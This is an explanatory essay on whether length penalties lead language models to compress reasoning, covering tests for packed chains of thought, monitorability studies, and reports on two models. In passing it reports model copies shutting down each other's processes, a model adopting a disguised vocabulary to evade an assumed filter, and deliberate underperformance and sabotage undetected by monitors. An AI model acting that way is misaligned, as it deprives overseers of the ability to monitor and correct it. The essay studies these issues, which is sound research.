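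A penalty on surprise removes phrases that are easy to predict. Each phrase adds little to the penalty, but together they add up over thousands of tokens, and the model can drop many of them without losing accuracy. It keeps a surprising token if the answer depends on it. The remaining text was therefore more surprising on average, and the surprise in its most predictable stretches rose from about 0.1 nats per token to at least 0.2.

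In one example, the model had to find the two-digit number whose cube is 912,673 and add up its digits. Before training with the information penalty, the model calculated 98³, rejected it, calculated 97³ and then checked its answer, which took 965 tokens. Afterwards, it wrote, still in plain English, that the cube root is about 97, confirmed this and finished in 210 tokens. It saved tokens by dropping the failed attempt and the repeated check, and may have done part of the search internally.

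### Networks that invented codes from nothing

Earlier research shows that neural networks can invent a code together. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) trained two small recurrent networks, a speaker and a listener. The speaker received one of 1,000 items, some far more common than others, and sent a message of up to 30 symbols with no preassigned meanings. The listener had to identify the item from the message.

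They often succeeded, but with long messages. With an alphabet of 40 symbols, messages averaged 29.4 symbols, weighted by how often each item came up, while the shortest possible code would have averaged 2.29. With 1,000 symbols, each symbol could carry more, and the speaker could have named almost any item with one symbol and an end marker, but it still used nearly all 30 places. Chaabouni and colleagues attribute this to the listener, which could tell longer messages apart more easily even before training.

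Adding a penalty for every symbol reduced the average message length to 7.22 symbols, but fewer training runs succeeded. A larger penalty brought the messages close to the shortest possible code, and with penalties above that level the networks never learned to communicate.

Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020), in *LazImpa*, introduced the cost gradually, according to

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{accuracy}^{45}}{10}$$

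The penalty per symbol was 0.0009 at 90% accuracy and 0.064 at 99%, so the networks could work out a code first and shorten it later. Rita and colleagues also made the listener guess after every symbol, which rewarded the speaker for putting the useful symbols first. The average message fell to 3.78 symbols.

The gradual length penalty didn't shorten the messages on its own, which seems to contradict the earlier study by Chaabouni and colleagues. The difference in schedule may explain this. Without the early guesses, the useful symbols came at the end of each message, so shortening a message removed them and accuracy fell. The lower accuracy then switched off the penalty. The earlier study kept the penalty fixed and averaged only the successful runs.

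These networks overcame the chicken-and-egg problem under much easier conditions than a language model would face. They had only 1,000 items to name, and the 2019 study used 1.28 billion messages per run. After every message, the listener learned from the correct item, not just from whether its choice was right. Above all, the networks started with no working language, so they lost nothing by trying a new one. A language model already has English, and a new code has to compete with it from the first attempt.

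Rita and colleagues also counted how many symbols the listener used, by replacing each symbol with a random one and checking whether the guess changed. Counting every item equally, the average message shrank from 29.6 symbols to 5.5, but the number of useful symbols fell only from 3.3 to 2.7. Telling 1,000 items apart takes about 10 bits, so the information per useful symbol rose from about 3.0 bits to 3.7, out of a possible 5.3. The code became slightly denser, but more than 23 of the 24 symbols removed from the average message had carried nothing the listener used.

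## Judging whether a shortened chain of thought is packed

Rita and colleagues' method of replacing one symbol at a time also works for a language model's reasoning. A tester edits the text, lets the model continue from the edited version, and checks how the answer changes. The length of the text doesn't show whether it is packed, because the text gets shorter both when a model packs two results into one token and when it stops writing them down.

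Individual results are easier to sort than whole chains, because in one chain a result may have its own token, two more may share a token, and the model may work out a fourth without writing anything. The tester therefore lists the results the problem needs and finds out where later computation gets each one.

### A worked example

In (17 + 25) × (8 − 5), the brackets come to 42 and 3, and the answer is 126. Neither 42 nor 3 reveals the other, so a token that carries both has to carry two separate pieces of information. Before training with a length penalty, a model might write, "First I add 17 and 25, which gives 42. Then I subtract 5 from 8, which gives 3." After training, it might write one of these before the answer:

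- "42, 3", which is trimming
- nothing at all, which is internalising
- "lantern", which is packing if later passes read both 42 and 3 from the word

If they don't, the model may have worked out both brackets internally, and "lantern" may only give it one more position at which to compute.

The most informative test is to change a value. In the trimmed version, the tester changes 42 to 52. A model that uses the written number will answer 52 × 3, or 156. If the tester changes the 3 to a 4 instead, the answer should be 42 × 4, or 168.

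Nobody can edit "lantern" in this way without knowing the code, but the tester can borrow a token from another problem. Suppose the model writes "meadow" when it solves (17 + 35) × (9 − 5), where the brackets come to 52 and 4. The tester puts "meadow" in place of "lantern", keeps the original question, and runs the whole text through the network again so that the key-value cache matches the new text. The answer then shows what the model took from the token:

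| Answer | Calculation | What the model took from "meadow" |
|---|---|---|
| 208 | 52 × 4 | Both results |
| 156 | 52 × 3 | Only the sum |
| 168 | 42 × 4 | Only the difference |
| 126 | 42 × 3 | Nothing |

The other explanation for an answer of 208 is that "meadow" stands for the finished product. To check, the tester can put a new request after the token, such as one for the sum of the two brackets' results. The model will answer 56 if it reads 52 and 4 from the token, but it can't work out the sum from 208 alone.

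One swap proves little, so the tester has to repeat this with many pairs of problems. Even altering a plain number doesn't always change the answer as predicted. It did in 74% of cases when Zhu and colleagues altered a written carry. An answer of 126 is also hard to interpret, because the model might be able to read the token but still work from the question instead. The tester can use mutual information to choose which tokens to swap, since a packed token has to carry information about both results across many problems.

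### Deleting, paraphrasing and handing over

Deleting text is simpler but less conclusive. Deleting "42" from "42, 3" removes one result, while deleting "lantern" would remove two. But the model might recover the lost results from the question. Current models can do this sum without writing anything, so a deletion probably wouldn't change the answer. The test needs problems that the model usually gets wrong when it has to answer immediately.

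Deletion also removes positions at which the model could compute. The tester should therefore compare a version with the words deleted to one with the words replaced by the same number of dots. If the dots restore the accuracy, the model needed the positions and not the words.

Paraphrasing tests whether the model depends on the exact wording. A second model rewrites the chain without seeing the question. Changing "42, 3" to "forty-two and three" keeps the results, but changing "lantern" to "lamp" loses what "lantern" meant in the code. A small drop in accuracy isn't evidence of a code, because unfamiliar wording can lower accuracy by itself. In one earlier experiment, models trained on paraphrased reasoning lost about 3 to 4% in performance. Packing can also survive a paraphrase, since the second model would preserve both results if they were packed into a token that people can read.

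The last test is to have another model continue from the shortened chain of thought. The tester hides the question's numbers and gives only the instruction to multiply the first bracket's result by the second's, because a model that saw the full question could work out the answer itself. The best model for this is a copy saved before the length penalty, because it has nearly the same abilities but never learned the code. This copy should get 126 from "42, 3" but fail with "lantern", while the trained model should succeed with "lantern". If neither does, the text probably didn't contain the results.

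| Test | Trimming ("42, 3") | Internalising (no text) | Packing ("lantern") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the remaining text | Each deleted number loses one result | There is nothing to lose | One deleted token loses both results |
| Alter a value | One result changes per edit | There is no value to alter | Both results change with one token |
| Paraphrase | The answer stays the same | The answer stays the same | The answer is wrong, unless people can read the code |
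| Continue without the question's numbers | Both models succeed | Both models fail | Only the trained model succeeds |

This table lists few positive signs specific to internalising, and a model that skipped the work altogether would look much the same. The first check is accuracy on hard problems, because a model that no longer does the steps should get more of those problems wrong. Linear probes, the simple classifiers that Zhu and colleagues used, can then test whether 42 and 3 are represented in the model's internal vectors. Failing to detect either number doesn't prove that the model skipped the work, since it may have reached 126 another way, such as by adding 17 × 3 and 25 × 3.

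### Comparing models after the same number of tokens

Before looking for coded reasoning, a tester can check whether the model is closer to the answer after, say, 500 tokens than it was at the same point before its chain of thought was shortened. It should be if it now puts more reasoning into each token. If it isn't, the shorter chain only means that the model stops sooner.

Carlon, Ginis and Algaba made this comparison in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (2026), using 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broader multiple-choice test. They interrupted the reasoning after a fixed number of tokens, closed it, and checked which answer letter the model scored highest. If a run had already finished, they generally kept its own answer. They shortened the reasoning of Qwen3-14B with prompts and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss models with the built-in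 setting for reasoning effort, without any extra training with a length penalty.

On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-14B got 50.4% right with no reasoning, 60.0% after 512 tokens, 70.8% after 2,048 and 76.6% after 8,192. Swapping in reasoning from a different question reduced accuracy by an average of 17.8 points across the stopping points. Shuffled and random tokens did less damage, presumably because they don't lead the model toward a wrong answer. The same controls are useful in tests of packing. A swapped chain can reduce accuracy just by misleading the model, so the tester should check whether the model gives the specific wrong answer that the swap predicts.

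One prompt asked for concise reasoning and announced a token limit. It shortened typical chains by 12 to 17%, but when chains were stopped at the same point, it changed accuracy only slightly, by between −0.5 and +1.3 points on GPQA Diamond and between −0.9 and +2.0 points on MMLU-Pro. The size of the announced limit had little effect on length. On GPQA Diamond, raising it from 512 to 16,384 tokens increased the median length only from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925.

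Another instruction, to be concise and give priority to an early usable answer, did better. It raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%. Part of the gain came from runs that had already finished, as the share of runs finished with a correct answer rose from 18.2% to 31.9%. But in the 2,476 pairs of runs where both versions were still reasoning, the concise version was 2.7 points more accurate (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 5.0). At 2,048 tokens, the overall gain was only one point and could have been chance.

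In these unfinished runs, the text was slightly more useful per token. Packing could explain this, but so could leaving out filler such as "Okay, let me think about this", which also lets a model get further in 512 tokens.

Comparing lengths can mislead about how dense the reasoning is. In the gpt-oss results, completed low-effort and medium-effort reasoning was 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than high-effort reasoning cut off at the same length. Carlon and colleagues found that most of the advantage at 512 tokens came from lower-effort runs finishing earlier, so the gap doesn't show that their text was far denser. Among unfinished runs, the differences were smaller and went in both directions.

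### Length penalties and what a monitor can see

Two 2026 studies of how a length penalty affects the readability of reasoning reached opposite results. Little (July 2026) reports that a monitor's detection rate fell from 60% to 48% for Qwen3-4B and from 69% to 49% for Qwen3-14B. The study included controls matched for length, which are necessary because a shorter text gives a monitor less evidence.

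Luc Feron and a co-author found that faithfulness rose. A chain of thought is faithful if it states what the model actually based its answer on. They trained Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B on about 2,400 maths problems, with eight attempts at each problem for Qwen3-4B. The reward was

$$R = \text{accuracy} \times \left(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\right), \qquad z = \frac{\text{length} - \mu}{s}$$

Accuracy is 1 or 0, $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the correct attempts at the same problem, and $\sigma$ turns $z$ into a number between 0 and 1. With $\alpha$ at 0.4, a correct answer always earns more than 0.6 and a wrong one earns nothing. This is much safer than subtracting a fixed penalty per token, which had lowered Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy by 18 points. With this reward, accuracy on AIME 2025 held up, although that check used only one attempt per problem. The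 strongest penalty reduced Qwen3-4B's output to about 15% of its original length.

To measure faithfulness, the researchers asked the models 5,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, with and without a hint such as a professor's opinion. They looked only at cases where the hint made the model change its answer to the suggested one. Another language model judged a chain faithful if it gave the hint as a reason for the answer. The more the penalty had shortened a model's maths reasoning, the more often it gave the hint as a reason.

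Shorter answers might be more faithful regardless of training, so the researchers calculated how faithful the original model would have been if it had written answers of the new lengths. At the strongest penalty, length left about 59% of the increase in faithfulness unexplained. The trained model was also more likely to acknowledge using the hint when asked afterwards, even when given a chain of thought the original model had written. The researchers found no convincing explanation for these results.

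### Why the two studies may disagree

Both studies used Qwen3-4B, so the choice of model can't be the whole explanation. The measurements probably matter more. An earlier study of length penalties measured faithfulness by searching for keywords such as "professor", and found that it fell. Feron and the co-author mostly reproduced those results when they counted mentions of the hint in that study's own models, but in the same models faithfulness rose with the penalty when they counted only chains that relied on the hint.

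A chain containing "the professor thinks it's C, but I should reason for myself" mentions the hint without acknowledging its use. A length penalty discourages this extra text and might leave only "the professor says C, so C", which is shorter and more honest. Moving the hint within the prompt also changed the scores considerably.

Shortening a model's reasoning can raise faithfulness while lowering a monitor's detection rate. Longer reasoning contains plans, doubts and repeated references to what the model is doing, and any of these might give a monitor a clue. A model that drops them may still name a professor's hint, because that is the quickest way to justify the answer. If a task has no such hint, the model may not need to write the revealing part. This would reconcile the two studies, but testing it directly would require applying both measures to the same trained models.

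Neither result shows packing. Trimming, internalising and packing could all make a monitor miss more, so a lower detection rate doesn't show which one happened. The rise in faithfulness is slight evidence against a hidden code, because another model could read the admissions. But a sentence about a professor could stay in plain English even if the model used a code for its calculations.

The same experiments include a clear case of skipped work. Feron and a co-author gave Qwen3-4B a text of about 2,500 tokens with one spelling mistake and asked it to count the errors. The original model went through the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After training with the penalty, it was right 84% of the time, and in half of its wrong answers it had considered whole paragraphs at once and reported no mistakes. When the researchers asked it to work step by step, it went back to checking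 each word, so it could still use that method but did so less often.

In another task, the model had to move one function out of a larger piece of code and return all the code. The most heavily penalised version often stopped copying soon after making the change. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later part also needed editing, its performance recovered completely. A language model reading the chain of thought couldn't detect the decision to leave text out, because that decision wasn't written there. This resembles internalising, although the chain of thought omits a choice about how much to do rather than an intermediate result.

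### Illegible reasoning

Packed text might look strange, and some models do write strangely. In 2025, Arun Jose had a language model rate how hard it was to read the reasoning of 14 models on GPQA Diamond. Of the ten reasoning models, only the six from Anthropic stayed readable. The other four, DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero, QwQ and Qwen3-235B, sometimes mixed unrelated words and other languages into their reasoning so that people couldn't follow it, then gave a normal answer. R1 and R1-Zero were trained from DeepSeek-V3, which almost never did this, so reinforcement learning is the likely cause.

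To find out whether QwQ used the illegible text, Jose divided each chain of thought into chunks of about 5,000 characters. He cut the chain off at the first chunk that scored high for illegibility and made the model answer from what was left. The number of wrong answers rose by 36%. He concluded that the illegible text was useful to the model.

Readers objected that the cut also removed useful text. Consider a chain that reads "17 + 25 = 42, velvet velvet 42 × 3 = 126 velvet". If the tester cuts it at the first "velvet", the model also loses the readable multiplication, so a drop in accuracy would not be evidence about "velvet". Jose repeated the test with chunks of 500 characters and got similar results, which makes chunk size a less likely cause. But the cut still removes everything after the first bad chunk, including any good chunks.

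A fairer version would delete only the words that make no sense and then train the model on the edited chains, so that it gets used to the gaps. One reader predicted, with 90% confidence, that accuracy would fall by no more than 3%. Jose expected a larger drop for chains as illegible as those of OpenAI's o3, partly because it is hard to tell which words are meaningless. In one of his examples, the word "three" appears amid nonsense, and three is the correct answer. Jose had considered this experiment but hadn't run it.

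Jose also took 100 samples from QwQ for every question and checked whether illegible chains were right more often. The average correlation was close to zero, at 0.061. He takes this as evidence against an efficient code, because a better way to reason should produce better results, though a packed code could be equally accurate and merely shorter. The stronger evidence is that the illegible passages come mostly towards the end of long chains, and that the reasoning is less legible on harder questions even after adjusting for length. This doesn't fit well with a code learned to save tokens, which should make chains shorter.

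Jose's preferred explanation is that the strange tokens are vestigial. Reinforcement learning rewards everything in a successful attempt, including words that happened to come before a useful step. Such a word might prompt the next step without holding any result, or it might only give the model another forward pass. Either case would count here as internalising with leftover text. The swap test could check this explanation, because swapping in a vestigial word from another problem shouldn't change the answer predictably.

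### The entropy of token frequencies

If training makes models pack more into each token, they should use their vocabulary more evenly, which would raise the entropy of their token frequencies. A small informal test found lower entropy instead. It compared reasoning written for the same prompts by Qwen3-4B, which was trained by reinforcement learning, and by a version without that training. The reinforcement-trained model's reasoning had about 0.7 bits less entropy per token. Reasoning from Qwen3-8B also had lower entropy than ordinary answers, continuations by the base model, and reasoning that a Qwen2.5 model wrote when asked to think first.

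This quantity estimates H(T), so a fall of 0.7 bits slightly lowers the most information a token can carry. The information tokens carry about intermediate results could still have risen, as long as it stayed below that limit.

The author calls the evidence weak. Text written for users contains varied adjectives that sound good but convey little, so dropping them would lower the entropy without making the reasoning less dense. Entropy might also fall early in training, as the model drops these words, and rise later if it begins to compress its reasoning. Checking for this pattern would require many saved versions of the model from a single training run. The author found no public set of these and couldn't do a training run that put enough pressure on length.

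The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of a length penalty, because it is between models with and without reinforcement learning. Even a penalty strong enough to cause packing might not change the total much. If only one token in a hundred held two results, the frequencies of the other 99 would dominate the measurement. The result does make it unlikely that Qwen3-4B has replaced most of its reasoning with a code that uses the whole vocabulary evenly.

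### Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The claim that a commercial model has invented its own language goes back to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Belshaw quotes a passage from it under the heading of a "private language". The passage doesn't use that term, and Belshaw is inclined to call the text compression rather than language.

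Anthropic describes the reasoning of Mythos 5 as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models. The text is usually full of jargon or written like a telegram, and in rare cases it is almost completely illegible. To review the training, Anthropic had earlier Claude models summarise several hundred thousand transcripts, and researchers read many of the summaries and some of the transcripts. They found illegible reasoning during long attempts at a few training tasks. The model began to use invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis, and usually returned to a more normal style just before using a tool or replying to a person.

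The worst case was a card puzzle. Near the end of training, the model started each attempt in understandable language, but most attempts with long reasoning gradually became incomprehensible. The transcript Anthropic published looks chaotic, but a reader who knows solitaire can follow parts of it. It names cards by rank and suit, uses arrows for moves and lists which cards would have to occupy the spare cells at the same time. Each card has its own symbol, so this is closer to trimming than to packing. The same transcript contains rows of skull emojis, a German curse and a long scream. These use tokens and seem to record no results, so the passage as a whole is a poor example of compression.

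A symbol could still have a second meaning that no reader notices. The swap test could also check for this. The tester would replace one card with another and see whether the model's next moves change only as the rules of the game require.

Anthropic uses "denser" to describe the style. In its account of the illegible passages, it gives no figure for information per token and doesn't name density or a length penalty as the cause. People who tried the model before its release also complained of dense writing that was hard to follow. They may have meant its replies, in which case the habit isn't limited to private reasoning.

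There are two hints about causes, but neither is conclusive. First, technical errors exposed the chain of thought to the training signal in a small fraction of attempts. Anthropic tested the model's monitorability for this reason, but it doesn't say that the errors made the text harder to read. Second, Anthropic asked an earlier Claude model to review a draft of the assessment, and that model wrote that the company had expected some of the declines as side effects of other improvements. It listed readability among the declines but didn't specify which ones the company had expected.

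Another Anthropic test is more relevant to internalising. It used maths and physics questions with a limited number of known solutions, and measured how often a correct answer came with one of those solutions in the reasoning. The rate for Mythos 5 was about the same as for other recent Claude models. It should have dropped if Mythos 5 had begun to do many more steps without writing them down. The test checks for the main idea of a solution, such as a theorem, so it could miss a model that states the theorem but leaves out the arithmetic.

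The UK's AI Security Institute independently tested Mythos 5 and found that it could often complete both its main task and a hidden harmful one without any written reasoning. The institute concluded that Mythos 5 would be harder to monitor than other Anthropic models. Anthropic agrees that it is harder to monitor than recent Opus models, but considers it about as easy to monitor as Claude Mythos Preview, or slightly easier.

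A current model may also change its wording on purpose, so a strange word may be a disguise for a single ordinary meaning. In one case, several copies of Mythos 5 were accidentally sharing a workspace while they worked on maths problems, and they shut down one another's processes. Some of them wrongly assumed that a filter was searching their reasoning for keywords, and decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". Replacing a word to get past a filter doesn't make the text any shorter.

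### OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. It reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being caught, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors. The overview doesn't mention how much reasoning each token carries.

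Shorter output doesn't seem to be the full explanation either. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) as reporting significantly lower monitorability than Sol's "across most output token lengths". This means that at most lengths, a monitor gets less from Astra's output than from a similar amount of Sol's. Astra could be packing several reasoning steps into single tokens, but it could also be leaving out incriminating sentences and replacing them with harmless ones of similar length.

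OpenAI's most relevant statement about packing is that it has seen no evidence of steganographic reasoning, meaning reasoning hidden inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text. The "lantern" code would be an example. OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This follows if a model that hides nothing in its text can conceal only the reasoning it can do without writing. Astra can do four or five hops without writing, which is more than earlier models could, so it could conceal more. OpenAI's conclusion also depends on how well its tests would have detected a code, and the overview doesn't describe those tests.

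According to Fortune, several outside experts were alarmed by Astra's reported looped design because they feared that other companies would adopt the technique and take it further, until people could no longer see a model's reasoning steps at all. They weren't necessarily worried that the design made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. More looping would make it easier for a model to internalise reasoning steps, but it wouldn't let a token carry more.
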